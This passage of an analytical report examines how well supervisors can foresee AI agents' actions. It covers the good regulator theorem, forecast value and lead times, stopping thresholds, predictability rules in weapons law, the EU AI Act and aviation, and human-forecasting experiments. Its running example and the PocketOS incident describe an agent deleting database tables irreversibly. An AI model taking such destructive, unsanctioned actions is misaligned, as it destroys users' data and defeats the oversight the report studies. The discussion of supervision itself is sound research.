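Critics have attacked both the slogan and the proof. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He objects that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and that a regulator that only copied that state as its output would count as a model. Another post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main theorem correct but trivial. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only some good regulators. Conant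 and Ashby had already conceded that a more complicated regulator could do equally well without being a model.

Two attempts at repair are more informative for a supervisor. Virgo and colleagues proved that whenever a regulator keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information arrives. Their theorem covers every good regulator, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the system.

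Wentworth asked when a regulator has to store a model, and gave four conditions. It must make the best possible decisions. It must receive information in stages, so that it has to keep some for later. It must store no more information than it needs. And the decisions it could face must depend on the later information and vary enough that any difference in its beliefs about the system could matter to at least one of them. Under these conditions, the regulator has to store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given its early information.

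Under the last condition, how much a supervisor needs to know depends on the range of decisions they might face. If the administrator only has to decide tonight whether to take a backup, one remembered fact from last month's run may be enough. If an alert could raise any of fifty problems, the administrator needs a broad picture of how the agent behaves, because they can't know in advance which part of its behavior will matter. Real supervisors don't make optimal decisions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but the reasoning seems sound.

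### Perfect control and useful anticipation

Johansson and colleagues claim that feedforward requires perfect knowledge of disturbances. This is right if control means removing all variation, which may be all they had in mind, since they go on to write of "perfect feedforward control". In the four-by-four case, only a perfect forecast makes every night good. But an administrator would be foolish to reject an 80 per cent forecast for being imperfect, because it raises the share of good nights from 25 to 80 per cent.

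Work in control engineering supports the weaker requirement. *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control* (Lin, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) defines the "prediction power" of a forecast as how much it lowers a controller's cost when the controller makes the best use of it instead of ignoring it. The paper finds that even forecasts only weakly related to the actual disturbances can lower that cost significantly.

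They also argue that the size of a forecast's error is a poor guide to its value. An agent might always underestimate how long a job will take by two hours. A supervisor who has noticed the pattern can add two hours and have an exact forecast. If another agent's estimates are off by only half an hour, but are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, its supervisor can't tell which way to correct them.

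Johansson and colleagues also argue, following Weinberg and Weinberg, that a regulator loses information when it succeeds. They call this the fundamental regulator paradox. A supervisor can recover some of the information by recording what the agent tried to do. If the administrator makes the old tables read-only and the log shows three refused attempts to delete them, the forecast was right even though no data was lost. The paradox is most serious when a precaution also hides what would have happened without it, as when the administrator cancels the run.

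### Enough time to respond

A forecast has to arrive early enough for the supervisor to use it. If $L$ is its lead time, then

$$L \ge t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}.$$

Suppose the administrator takes five minutes to notice an alert, ten to decide what it means and 25 to make a backup. A forecast that the agent will delete the old tables at 3:00 must arrive by 2:20 to leave time for the backup. If the administrator instead sends a stop command, which takes only one minute, the forecast can arrive as late as 2:44. The necessary lead time therefore depends on the response, and a forecast that comes too late for the best response may still leave time for a cruder one.

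The times also vary. An administrator who usually notices an alert within five minutes may take two hours if they are asleep at night, so a lead time based on the average response will sometimes be far too short. The time to decide also includes the time to make the forecast, which may be why the people who tried to plan in three minutes did poorly in Feigh's airline experiment.

Supervisors can gain time by speeding up the response or by slowing down the process. Ashby gives the example of port staff who learn by cable that a ship with a perishable cargo is on its way. Designers of nuclear plants use what Wahlström and Rollenhagen call the grace rule, which requires that a minimum period, sometimes 30 minutes, pass before anyone needs to act.

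How far ahead a supervisor needs to see is a separate question from how quickly they can respond. In *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, Yu et al. studied a controller that plans over a limited window of predictions, takes the first step and then plans again. For a task of $T$ steps, the controller needs predictions only about $\log T$ steps ahead to keep its total cost within a fixed amount of the lowest possible. The window for a 10,000-step task is therefore only about twice as long as the window for a 100-step task.

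That is encouraging for long tasks, but the result is for linear systems in which the penalty grows with the square of the deviation. In those systems a controller can correct today's error tomorrow, which a supervisor can't do after the loss of a table that has no backup. Millner and Heyen (2017) ask whether short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones when people can adjust their decisions as new information arrives. In the database move they often can, because the administrator can adjust the copying speed every ten minutes and doesn't need to know at midnight how busy the server will be at five. But a backup has to be complete before the deletion, so the administrator needs the longer forecast for that decision.

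### A weak forecast against a late reaction

Whether a supervisor should react or anticipate depends on how quickly the information behind a reaction goes out of date. As a simple model, suppose an agent sometimes uses more of a server's capacity than usual and sometimes less, and the administrator adjusts other jobs to compensate. Let $\varphi$ be the correlation between deviations from usual use in consecutive ten-minute steps. If the correlation decays by the same factor each step, deviations $\tau$ steps apart have a correlation of $\varphi^{\tau}$.

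An administrator who reacts after a delay of $\tau$ steps is working from a measurement that is $\tau$ steps old. The best correction based on it leaves a share $1-\varphi^{2\tau}$ of the original variance. An administrator who instead acts on a forecast that has a correlation of $\rho$ with the actual deviation is left with a share $1-\rho^2$. Anticipating is therefore better when

$$\rho > \varphi^{\tau}.$$

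The following figures are an illustration, with $\varphi = 0.9$ and a rather poor forecast, $\rho = 0.5$.

| Delay before the reaction takes effect | Variance left after reacting | Variance left after acting on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 19% | 75% |
| 3 steps | 47% | 75% |
| 6 steps | 72% | 75% |
| 7 steps | 77% | 75% |
| 10 steps | 88% | 75% |

With a delay of one step, reacting works far better than acting on the forecast, so an administrator who can use only one source of information should ignore the forecast. With a delay of seven steps or more, even this poor forecast works better than reacting. A forecast with $\rho = 0.8$ works better from three steps on. An administrator who can combine the forecast with the old measurement will do at least as well as with either alone.

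The calculation assumes conditions favourable to a late reaction: the administrator knows how old the measurement is and corrects for only part of the observed deviation. If they correct for all of it, the remaining variance is $2(1-\varphi^{\tau})$ times the original. After seven steps this is 104 per cent of the original, slightly worse than doing nothing. Hollnagel similarly notes that people in psychological studies performed worse when feedback was delayed.

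Reaction is even less useful when the agent is erratic. If $\varphi$ is only 0.3, reacting one step late leaves 91 per cent of the variance, and a forecast with $\rho = 0.5$ is already better at that delay. But an agent whose behaviour changes this quickly is probably also harder to forecast, so $\rho$ may fall too. The value of $\rho$ for people who supervise real agents can't be derived from the model and has to be measured in experiments. The model also assumes that all deviations are reversible, so it understates the case for anticipation where they are not.

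### When a warning justifies stopping

Sometimes the choice is simply whether to stop a run before it does damage. Let $p$ be the probability that the run will fail, $C$ the cost of stopping it, and $B$ the loss that stopping would avert if it was going to fail. Stopping pays when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

$$pB > C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{B}.$$

Laws and safety standards sometimes fix such a threshold in advance, but otherwise the supervisor has to estimate these quantities.

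The relevant probability is the chance that a run will fail once the system has flagged it, which can be much lower than the system's accuracy suggests. Suppose that 5 per cent of an agent's runs fail, and that a warning system flags 80 per cent of the runs that will fail and 20 per cent of those that will succeed. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 will fail, and the system flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 that will succeed. Only 40 of the 230 warnings, or about 17 per cent, are correct.

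If a failure is ten times as bad as a stop, the threshold is 10 per cent, and the supervisor should stop the run when a warning comes, because the 230 stops prevent failures that together would be as bad as 400 stops. If a failure is only four times as bad as a stop, the threshold is 25 per cent, and the supervisor should let the run continue, because the same 230 stops would prevent failures only as bad as 160 stops.

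The warning also makes no difference when the possible loss is very large. Of the 770 runs without a warning, ten still fail, or about 1.3 per cent. If a failure costs more than 77 times as much as stopping, the supervisor should stop every run. This warning system can change a sensible decision only when a failure costs between about 6 and 77 times as much as stopping. The same reasoning applies to any other precaution that averts the loss. For example, losing a company's records may cost far more than 77 times as much as a one-minute backup, in which case the administrator should make the backup every night regardless of any forecast.

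The value of a warning also depends on how often the agent fails. If 20 per cent of runs fail, half of the same system's warnings are correct, but if only 1 per cent fail, about 4 per cent of its warnings are correct. So as an agent becomes more reliable, its supervisor has less reason to act on any particular warning, unless the warnings improve as well. Overall accuracy is no help in judging warnings, because a forecaster who always predicts success in the original example is right 95 per cent of the time, more often than the warning system, but never prevents a failure.

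The calculation so far assumes that stopping has a fixed cost and always averts the loss, but interventions in a running agent can be less dependable. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares pairs of agent runs that start from identical conditions, one with an intervention and one without. A recovery is a task that fails without the intervention and succeeds with it, and a disruption is the reverse. With the small language model Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, a question-answering test, there were 11 disruptions and only 7 recoveries, so the interventions did net harm, though these are small numbers from one set of runs.

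A formula shows why the agent's failure rate matters here. If an intervention rescues a share $r$ of the runs that would fail and ruins a share $d$ of those that would succeed, it raises the success rate only when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

For another model, GLM, the same paper reports a threshold of 74 per cent. GLM failed on 85.3 per cent of its tasks without help, and the interventions had positive or neutral effects under every condition tested. By the formula, a threshold of 74 per cent would mean that an intervention is almost three times as likely to ruin a good run as it is to rescue a bad one.

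In the earlier example, a warning raised the chance of failure from 5 to 17 per cent. That is enough to justify stopping the agent when a failure could do ten times as much harm as the stop, but it is far below 74 per cent. If an administrator responded to such a warning by rewriting the agent's instructions halfway through the job, they could easily ruin more runs than they rescued. It would probably be better to pause the agent before its next irreversible step and look at what it has done.

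## Predictability requirements in weapons policy, law and safety engineering

Governments and standards bodies have to write their rules before they know anything about a particular run, so they can't compare the harm of stopping it with the harm of letting it continue, as a supervisor can. Most of the rules below require somebody to foresee or understand what a machine will do, but define how well only with words like "sufficiently" and "appropriate", although aviation regulators use numbers.

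### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. On 12 May 2021 it recommended that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

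The main legal reason for requiring predictability is that the law already forbids weapons that users can't direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they can't limit. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies this rule to opaque weapons. If users can't understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, using it amounts to "blind firing". The concern is greater when machine learning lets the weapon's behaviour change after an attack has begun.

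The ICRC reads the law as requiring commanders, before they activate the weapon, to judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful. Their judgment must cover the whole area and period of the weapon's operation, including any changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks commanders can do this only under strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings, and these limits are constraints in Ashby's sense.

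Landmines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons, show that understanding how a weapon works is not enough to predict its effects. The soldier who lays a mine knows how it works and that it will probably explode when someone steps on it, but not who that will be.

The ICRC also doubts that commanders could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm of weapons if they had only probability distributions. This argument seems too broad, because gunners also have only a probability distribution for where a shell will land. But they have measured it over many firings in similar conditions, which nobody can do for a swarm in surroundings where it has never operated. A better test would be whether the forecast probabilities were accurate in comparable conditions. The ICRC doesn't specify how accurate they would have to be.

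### Two meanings of "predictable"

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had already studied these terms. *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced UNIDIR's report *The Black Box, Unlocked*, describes significant ambiguity about what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for an intelligent system.

Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the report, separates technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can foresee its individual actions. A drone that maps underground tunnels may do its job well every time, yet its users can't foresee its route because they don't know the tunnels. The database agent was also technically but not operationally predictable, since it copied every record correctly on forty nights but deleted the old tables at different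 times. A rule that requires only "predictability" leaves open whether good test results are enough.

### The US directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and US officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that no single level suits every weapon and situation.

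Its testing requirements are more specific. Tests must show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further input. An administrator could similarly tell the database agent to finish by eight and change only certain tables, or else stop and ask. If the agent keeps to those limits, the administrator could rely on them without foreseeing each step.

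The directive requires the department to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it does not specify a failure rate. It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

### The UN talks after the 2026 review conference

States have discussed a common rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument.

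GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Under the draft, states should also ensure that the effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use", including through limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Another provision would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, which would help keep the commander's original forecast valid.

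The draft gives no test for "adequately". According to a United Nations transcript of the group's debate on a later paragraph, a delegate argued that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. The delegate also remarked that terms with separate technical meanings are difficult to use. The argument ties the standard to the decision a person has to make, as Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem does, but a commander still wouldn't know from it how often a forecast may be wrong.

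States revised the text before the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Three days earlier, Human Rights Watch had urged them in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to keep provisions requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The adopted definition covers weapons and components "operating together". In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the part that identifies a target may change with circumstances, so commanders may be unable to say beforehand which parts make up the system whose effects they have to anticipate.

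The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A clear majority had at first backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Russia refused the word "negotiate", so states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left its legal force open and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters article carried by ThePrint. Existing law on indiscriminate weapons still applies, but the talks have produced no binding rule specifically on how well commanders must anticipate an autonomous weapon's effects.

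### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. Its Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so the article would usually cover an agent that ranked job applicants but not one doing an ordinary database move.

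The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, to detect and deal with anomalies and "unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

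Article 14 therefore doesn't require the overseer to forecast what the system will do next. Knowing the system's limitations helps with forecasting, but most of the listed abilities are for reacting. An overseer could have all of them and still be too late to prevent a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

The article's only numerical requirement is that two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which applies to most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy but sets no general minimum.

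Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Control before the harm and oversight after it

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the Act assumes oversight works, without giving evidence or clearly defining what it requires. They propose separating control from oversight, which policy documents often confuse. Control is operational, happens beforehand or in real time, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is either a policy and governance function or happens afterwards, and is often meant to detect failures, repair them or give people an incentive to prevent future ones.

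Making the old tables read-only before the database move is control, and so is stopping the agent during the night. Reading the logs the next morning is oversight. "Control" here covers feedforward and feedback that comes early enough to prevent harm. The distinction is less clear when a person watches a run and steps in. Manheim and Homewood call the watching "active oversight" and the stepping in "control", and insist that oversight can prevent a failure only if somebody has a means of control.

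Manheim and Homewood argue that control in advance requires defined limits, a known system and sufficient feedback, while real-time intervention requires a person to understand the system and respond before the harm occurs. Some systems allow neither kind of control, and others allow only one. A car's fuel injection, for example, is too fast for a person to supervise in real time, but engineers understand it well enough to set limits in advance. Code changes by a language model pose a different problem, because even the people developing a complex program often don't know what a change will affect. Manheim and Homewood conclude that watching such changes as they happen isn't meaningful oversight, although developers can still test the code.

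They therefore want developers to show, for each risk, why the chosen form of supervision should work and how it could fail. Where no better measure exists, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If monitoring covers 90 per cent of an agent's risky actions and detects 80 per cent of the faults among them, and the supervisor can repair half of those detected, then the supervisor can repair 36 per cent of all the faults. This product can be measured, but it reflects only how well people catch and repair faults, not how well they foresee them.

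### Numbers and determinism in aviation

Airworthiness rules in the United States and Europe also use a vague phrase, requiring that a failure that would be catastrophic for a large aircraft be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, regulators interpret this as an average of about one failure per billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. Less severe failures have looser limits of about $10^{-7}$ per hour for hazardous ones and $10^{-5}$ for major ones.

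The figure of one in a billion comes from a short calculation. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally:

$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

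Nobody can verify such a rate by testing alone. If a system runs for $n$ hours without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$ per hour. Showing a rate below $10^{-9}$ would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers instead combine measured failure rates for components with an analysis of how failures could coincide. Similarly, if the database agent makes forty correct moves in a row, its supervisor can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 7 per cent per move, and only if tonight's job resembles the earlier ones.

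For software, the guidance relies on strict development and testing. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, bases its requirements on how serious a failure would be, but doesn't assign a failure rate to the code. At the most critical level, tests must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's result. Engineers must also establish the longest time critical tasks can take. They need the software to be deterministic, which in practice means the same inputs and starting state lead to the same result within a known time.

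Determinism makes the software predictable to engineers who know its state and inputs, but a pilot may know neither and so may be surprised by what it does. Pilots rely instead on published limits for using automatic flight guidance, such as those on altitude, speed and weather.

| Rule or proposal | Whose prediction counts | What they must foresee | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal | Commanders and other users | The weapon's effects, including every possible strike | None |
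| GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 | Those responsible for the weapon's use | Its effects in attack | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Testers, commanders and operators | Whether it works as intended, within the intended time and area | No general figure |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | No explicit forecast; its capacities and limitations | None for predictability |
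| Aircraft system safety | The manufacturer's engineers, subject to the regulator's review | How often each type of failure will occur | Yes, by severity |
| Critical aircraft software | The manufacturer's engineers, subject to the regulator's review | Results and timing for given inputs | Time limits, but no failure rate |

### Whether supervisors need a fixed minimum

The predictability a task requires should depend on how much harm an error could do and whether the supervisor can undo it. Suppose an administrator correctly foresees 95 per cent of an agent's actions. That may be enough if the agent drafts emails that somebody reads before sending. If the agent deletes 200 tables without a backup, the administrator will fail to foresee about ten of the deletions. The cost-based threshold of the previous section adjusts to this difference, while a fixed threshold would be too strict for the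 emails or too lax for the deletions. An ICRC (2019) working paper similarly argues that people can tolerate less autonomy in tasks that risk death, injury or damage to property.

The counterargument is that supervisors need a minimum level of predictability, below which they don't run the agent however useful it seems. An administrator working at two in the morning can't reliably estimate how much harm a failure would do, and a manager who wants the job finished has a reason to underestimate it. A rule that requires only "appropriate" predictability leaves the decision to these people. Someone can set a fixed minimum in advance and check an agent against it before anything goes wrong.

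A predictability floor can take account of the stakes, as in aviation, where limits become stricter as the consequences of failure become worse. Engineers can list an aircraft's functions and classify the failures of each, but this is much harder for an agent that can run any command. A company could start by setting floors only for actions it can't reverse, and leave the supervisor to judge the rest.

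Such a floor would need to apply to the supervisor's forecasts as well as the agent's reliability score. A company might require that an administrator who has seen the task and the agent's plan foresee more than 99 per cent of permanent deletions at least ten minutes before they happen. The administrator would have to foresee about 300 deletions in a row under similar conditions to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Most companies could not collect that record from real losses, so they would have to test the administrator's forecasts on copies of the database.

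## Experiments on how well people foresee what AI systems will do

Researchers have mostly tested people's forecasts on systems simpler than a database agent, such as programs that play games or chatbots that answer one question at a time. People forecast most of these systems poorly, though they can learn some patterns of failure quite well.

### Guessing how a landing will end

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) reports perhaps the most direct test. In it, 119 students played 30 rounds of a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags on the moon. The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by a neural network and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75 per cent of the flight, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. Students could earn money for correct guesses but got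 no feedback between guesses.

In these recordings, the network and the operator each succeeded on 60 per cent of landings. Only some of the students knew whether the network or the operator was flying.

| Share of correct guesses | AI's successes | AI's failures | Human's successes | Human's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew who was flying | 61.6% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Students who did not know | 58.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% | 66.2% |

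The students predicted the human better than the network in every comparison. The gap was there even when they didn't know whether a human or the network was flying, so their attitude to AI can't explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to the way the network flew. People usually try to steady the ship above the landing pad and then bring it down, but the network tended to fly outside the flags first and then slide the ship along the ground to the middle. It had learned to do this by playing many games with successful landing as its only goal. A student who had just spent 30 rounds trying to stay above the pad would probably take a ship outside the flags as a sign of trouble, even though this was normal for the network.

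The students' guesses about the network would have been almost useless to a supervisor. Sixty per cent of landings were successful, and students who knew who was flying guessed right about 59 per cent of the time. Always guessing "success" would have been right 60 per cent of the time but would never have warned of a crash, so a fairer test is how much a guess changed the odds. The network crashed about 48 per cent of the time when these students predicted a crash, and about 33 per cent of the time when they predicted success. By the rule $p > C/B$, such a forecast should change the decision whether to stop only if a crash does between two and three times as much harm as stopping. The correlation between guess and result was about 0.16 for the network and 0.35 for the human, compared with 0.5 for the "rather poor" forecast in the earlier illustration.

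The students didn't notice the difference. When asked how many guesses they had got right, they gave about the same number for the network as for the human.

The experiment used one network and one game that was new to nearly everyone, and the students had an hour to get used to it. It also required only a forecast of success or failure, which is easier than predicting what an agent will do next, as some supervisors must.

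### Whether people are the right benchmark

Most rules on weapons and high-risk AI leave open how predictable an AI system must be. Kandul and colleagues propose comparing the system with a person doing the same task. If observers can predict the person better, the AI is harder to control than a human would be, and somebody should look for a remedy.

The comparison is practical because a company already knows how closely it supervises a junior administrator who moves a database, so it could ask whether the agent is at least as easy to predict. The comparison also accounts for the difficulty of the task, since some landings are hard to predict no matter who is flying.

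The comparison with a human operator is a weak minimum standard, though. The students failed to foresee a third of the human operator's crashes, so an AI system could be as predictable as the human and still often surprise its supervisor. The result also depends on the choice of operator. One who had learned to slide the ship in from the side might have been just as hard to predict as the network, which would have closed the gap without making the network any easier to supervise. People are also usually slower than AI systems. A junior administrator who deletes tables one at a time gives a colleague a chance to notice, but PocketOS's agent did not.

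The benchmark can also favour the worse worker. Suppose a person fails at 10 per cent of jobs and the supervisor foresees and prevents two thirds of those failures, so about 3.3 per cent of jobs still go wrong. An agent that fails at 1 per cent of jobs does less damage, even if nobody foresees any of its failures, as long as the failures are equally serious. Kandul and colleagues accept that a loss in predictability has to be weighed against a gain in performance. A gap in predictability between the AI and the human is a good reason to investigate, but a company would still need to base its minimum for predictability on the harm an unforeseen failure could do.

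### Explanations of a game-playing program

One possible remedy is to show people what influences a system's choices. Researchers tried this on game-playing programs before today's language models existed. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a test in which people predicted the moves of a program that played Pacman. Some saw maps highlighting the objects that most influenced the program's choice, and others saw plain screenshots. The maps and the screenshots were equally helpful.

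Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game to study the question more closely in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. In each of 14 situations, a program controlling a tank had to attack one of four parts of the map, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The 124 participants, none of whom had ever taken a course in AI, predicted each attack and then saw what the program did. One group got no explanation. A second saw maps of what most influenced the program, a third saw bar charts of the future gains and losses it had estimated for each option, and a fourth saw both.

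Afterwards, people who had seen both explanations described how the program made decisions significantly better than people who had seen neither. But no group got better at predicting the program over the 14 situations, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation. In four situations, at least three quarters of the people with no explanation predicted correctly. When the program made a choice that people found counter-intuitive, all four groups did about as badly as random guessing, or worse. In one case, 77 per cent of people predicted wrongly. Most had expected the program to attack an enemy tank that was weak or was threatening a friendly unit, but it attacked elsewhere.

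The extra information sometimes hurt performance. In three situations, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the people with none predicted best. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account, while one person with no explanation predicted correctly by picking the enemy with the lowest health. The group with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

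Fourteen decisions in a simplified game may be too few for people to learn much. Still, the difference between describing an agent and predicting it matters for supervision. An administrator may be able to describe well how an agent generally works and still fail to predict its unusual choices, which are the ones they most need to foresee.

### Learning when a system fails

People do better when a system's failures follow a simple rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an assembly-line game played by online workers. An AI adviser called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. The worker could accept this advice or press a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice lost 16, so accepting paid only if Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The workers could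 not judge the objects themselves, so to earn money they had to learn when Marvin failed.

In the easiest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted a rule, such as all small circles, and right about everything else. Workers saw the result after each decision, and the share who made the best choice rose towards 100 per cent over the game. Bansal and colleagues traced one worker's decisions. After losing money on a small red circle, this worker stopped accepting advice on small red circles but still accepted it on small blue ones. The worker made most of their mistakes before round 45 and eventually realised that colour didn't matter.

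Workers earned less when the rule had two parts, for example red squares and small circles, or when the objects had more visible features. Randomness also made learning harder. Workers still improved when Marvin failed on only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others. When it failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the rest, they hardly improved, and the share choosing the best action stayed at about half.

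That last result may partly reflect the payments. With a 15 per cent failure rate outside the rule, accepting Marvin's advice there earned on average $0.85\times 4 - 0.15\times 16 = 1$ cent, instead of the 4 cents it would have earned if Marvin never failed there. Workers who stopped accepting its advice altogether therefore lost little. The experiment was also fairly small, with 25 workers in each condition, and Bansal and colleagues excluded the bottom quarter to remove people who weren't trying. The remaining workers may have learned more easily than typical users would.

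They advise developers to consider the pattern of a system's errors as well as its accuracy, and sometimes to accept a slightly less accurate system whose errors are easier to learn. They add that an update can undo what users have learned, even if it improves accuracy. The advice seems right for the database agent. An administrator could learn in a few nights that it mishandles phone numbers, provided somebody checks the copies each morning. If it also mishandled other columns at random, a few nights would not be enough. Yet *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

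### Generalising from a few answers

A chatbot's failures seldom follow a simple rule, and users guess what else it can do from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 of these guesses, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate.

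For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing a model's answer to one question didn't change people's confidence that it would answer the other correctly. For example, they saw little connection between a question about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. When they did see a connection, it could mislead them. After the language model Llama-2 70B correctly tracked football players who swapped positions, people became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but the model got that puzzle wrong.

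Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can do worse in use if people overestimate what it can do. In one example, the first model can do only arithmetic, while the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user works out the first model's limits and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it answers correctly. The same user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it 100 questions on each of the three subjects. It answers 200 of the 300 correctly. The success rate falls from 100 to 67 per cent, although the user gets twice as many correct answers. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the 100 wrong answers do.

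The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to imitate how people changed their estimates, then scored eight larger models on how well their answers matched these simulated expectations. When right and wrong answers had equal weight, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, to represent a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure, GPT-4 had the lowest, 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored 0.392. The reversal suggests that a capable model can lead people to expect too much of it. But the difference is small, the expectations came from BERT instead of directly from people, and all eight models are now old.

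Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people generalise badly because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and found no relation between how hard a problem was for people and whether ChatGPT solved it. Yet the 911 participants who forecast its answers expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for people. The effect was about half as strong as when other participants forecast a person's answers. Seeing ChatGPT fail on an easy problem also lowered participants' expectations of it more than seeing it fail on a hard one, which makes sense for a person but did not for ChatGPT.

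People may overlook that an AI system can be good at one thing and bad at another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because such failures would make the tool seem harder to predict. The average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference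 small enough to be due to chance.

Anthis and colleagues think the reason may be that both patterns were equally easy to see. They distinguish how closely a system's abilities match what people expect from how clearly people can see those abilities. For example, a calculator is very unlike a person, but most people know what it can do. If they are right, a supervisor can predict an agent's failures even when they differ from a human's, which fits the results of the assembly-line game. However, their experiment measured how much people would pay to use the tool, not whether people could tell which diagrams it would get wrong.

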